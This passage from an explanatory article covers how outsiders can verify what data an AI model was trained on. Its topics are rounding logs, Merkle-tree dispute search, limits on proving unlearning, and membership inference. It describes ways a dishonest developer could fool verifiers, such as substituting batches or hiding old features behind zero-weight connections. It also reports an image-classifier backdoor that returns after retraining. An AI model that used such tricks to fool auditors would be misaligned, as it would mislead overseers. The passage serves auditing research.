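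Differences remain when two results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose the GPUs round to whole numbers, and the developer's gets 2.4999, which rounds to 2, while the verifier's gets 2.5001, which rounds to 3. If the developer logged "down", the verifier rounds down too, and both get 2. But if the developer's GPU gets 1.9999 and rounds up to 2, while the verifier's gets 2.0001, copying "up" would give 3. The developer therefore logs "ignore" for results this close to a whole number.

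With this method, the verifier exactly reproduced complete training runs of a 23-million-parameter image classifier and fine-tuning runs of GPT-2. The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. The verifier needed only about 20 to 25 of the recorded rounding decisions per step, but the developer had to save millions because it couldn't predict which ones the verifier would need.

For GPT-2, the log took up about 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens. At that rate, a log for the hypothetical run's 20 trillion tokens would take up roughly 800 petabytes, more than 350 times the size of the full set of records. A larger model would also produce more rounding decisions per token.

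When the results don't match, the two sides can find the disputed step quickly by comparing Merkle trees built from hashes of their checkpoints. If the roots differ, they follow the first differing branch at each level down to the first checkpoint they disagree on. A judge then only has to repeat the training between the previous checkpoint, which they agree on, and that one. With a hash for each of the hypothetical run's 1.25 million steps, the search takes about 21 comparisons.

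The rounding log gives a dishonest developer a little freedom to alter the model. A developer who knew which GPU the verifier would use could choose which way to round each borderline result, and 20 such choices would allow about a million slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the developer still couldn't insert a backdoor of its choice, because every version comes from the declared data and settings, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

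Fixing the order of every addition removes the need for a rounding log. *Verde* (2025) introduced a library that fixes this order across different hardware, and Gensyn used it to train Open-1B. Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for each step, so many volunteers can share the work of checking the run.

The volunteers need to check every training step, because a random sample can miss undeclared documents. Open-1B's training took about 85,000 steps. If the developer had hidden one undeclared document in each of 250 steps, checking a random 1% of steps would have about a 92% chance of detecting the cheating. If all 250 documents were in a single step, the chance would be only 1%. The volunteers must also make sure that the checking software, which comes from the developer, reports its results correctly.

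*TAO* (2025) keeps the usual fast GPU programs, sets a separate, narrow tolerance for each operation, and narrows disputes down to a single operation. This is a sensible compromise for a company that won't accept training that takes five times as long, but a cheater could still make changes small enough to stay within the tolerances.

Cryptographic proofs could show that training was correct without revealing the data, but they are still far too slow for large models. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes for one training step on 16 images with a 10-million-parameter image classifier, compared with six seconds for their own method.

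Even a perfect check applies only to the model the verifier examined. If a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can hash them and compare the hash with the verified model's. Customers who can only send prompts can't tell whether the verified model is the one answering them. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a certificate for checking whether a developer did or didn't use an example. People can make both checks if the training data is public, but can only check for undeclared data if just the parameters are public. People who can only use the model online can't make either check.

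### Why parameters and answers can't prove absence

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that examining a model's parameters cannot, in general, establish whether it trained on a particular book, because different data can lead to the same parameters.

Training uses the average gradient of a batch. Two examples with gradients of 5 and 1 for some parameter produce the same update as two others with gradients of 4 and 2, because both pairs average 3. A real model has far too many parameters for such a simple match, but the averages of large batches tend to be similar. Thudi and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the probability of finding a near match approaches 1 as batches grow.

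A dishonest developer could fake a deletion by editing the log and leaving the model unchanged. In the log, it would replace each batch that contained the example it claimed to delete with another batch that produced almost the same update. A verifier who allows a small error would accept the edited log.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small classifier of handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the substitute batches gave parameters within about 0.000001 of the originals. This is less impressive than it sounds, because at their learning rate of 0.01, swapping one image in a batch of 1,000 moves the parameters by only a hundred-thousandth of the difference between the two images' gradients.

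The argument is strongest against logs that a developer can write after training. If the developer had published a Merkle root of its data and batch order before training, it couldn't substitute other batches later. Thudi and colleagues also assume that the verifier has to tolerate rounding errors, but a verifier of a run like Open-1B doesn't. Their experiment doesn't show that anyone could find a substitute that matches to the last bit. They conclude that a developer can prove only that it followed a particular procedure, such as retraining without the example, and that outsiders must be able to inspect that procedure.

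A model's answers are even weaker evidence. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) proved that no score based only on a model's outputs can show that the model has lost what it learned from deleted data. For any model that passes such a test, they can construct another that gives identical outputs but still contains the old information. They add the original model's internal features to a hidden layer and connect them to the output with weights of zero, so the features don't affect any answer but can still be read by someone with access to that layer.

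They also tested an image classifier with a backdoor, assuming that the developer had found only 10% of the poisoned images. Editing one layer reduced the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. Retraining without the known poisoned images left it at 76% to 100%, because the other 90% were still in the data. The edited model would therefore do better in a test of outputs, but its earlier layers still held the trigger, and the backdoor returned after one to ten further training steps.

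Someone who only wants a company's chatbot to stop repeating their address may not care what remains in its hidden layers. What remains matters much more if the company publishes the parameters, because other people can then train the model further. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend comparing each layer with those of models retrained without the data, but most developers want to avoid that retraining.

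### What an outsider can test without records

Membership inference is a method for testing, from a model's behaviour, whether it was trained on a particular text. In the simplest version, the tester measures the model's loss on the text and compares it with the loss on similar texts that the model hasn't seen. An unusually low loss suggests that the text was in the training data. The tester needs the probabilities the model assigns to the text, which a company may not provide.

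The signal is usually weak for a text that appeared only once. In the planted-sequence experiment from *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, the test scored only 0.59 for a single copy, where guessing scores 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of texts outside the training data would detect only about 9% of texts that appeared in it once, so the author of the gear-hub post would learn almost nothing from such a test.

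A newspaper can do better by combining many articles. If each article gave an independent signal of the same strength, a test based on 100 of them would score about 0.99. But the newspaper also needs comparable articles that the model never saw. It could use articles published after training, but these cover different events and mention new names, so the model may predict them less accurately for reasons unrelated to membership.

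An author can avoid this problem by preparing before she publishes. Suppose she generates 1,000 random strings of words, hides one in her web pages and keeps the other 999 private. If the model never trained on the published string, that string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss of the 1,000. Placing it on many pages would make training on it easier to detect, unless the developer's deduplication removes the repeats. This method doesn't help with books and posts that are already online.

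A positive result shows only that the model probably trained on the text, not which copy it used, at which training step, or under what licence. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because a model can train on a text and show no detectable trace of it by the end of training, as happened with Speck and Shepard's passages. Choi and colleagues' verifier has a large advantage because it can test the checkpoint saved just after the model used the text.

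Comparing the versions of a model from before and after a deletion can reveal which records were deleted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deleted records from small image classifiers that overfitted their data, using a method that gave the same result as retraining. An attacker with only the new model couldn't identify the deleted records better than by guessing, but with both the old and new models, the attacker's test scored 0.89 to 0.98. If large models behave similarly, anyone who keeps an old copy of a published model could find out whose data the developer removed.
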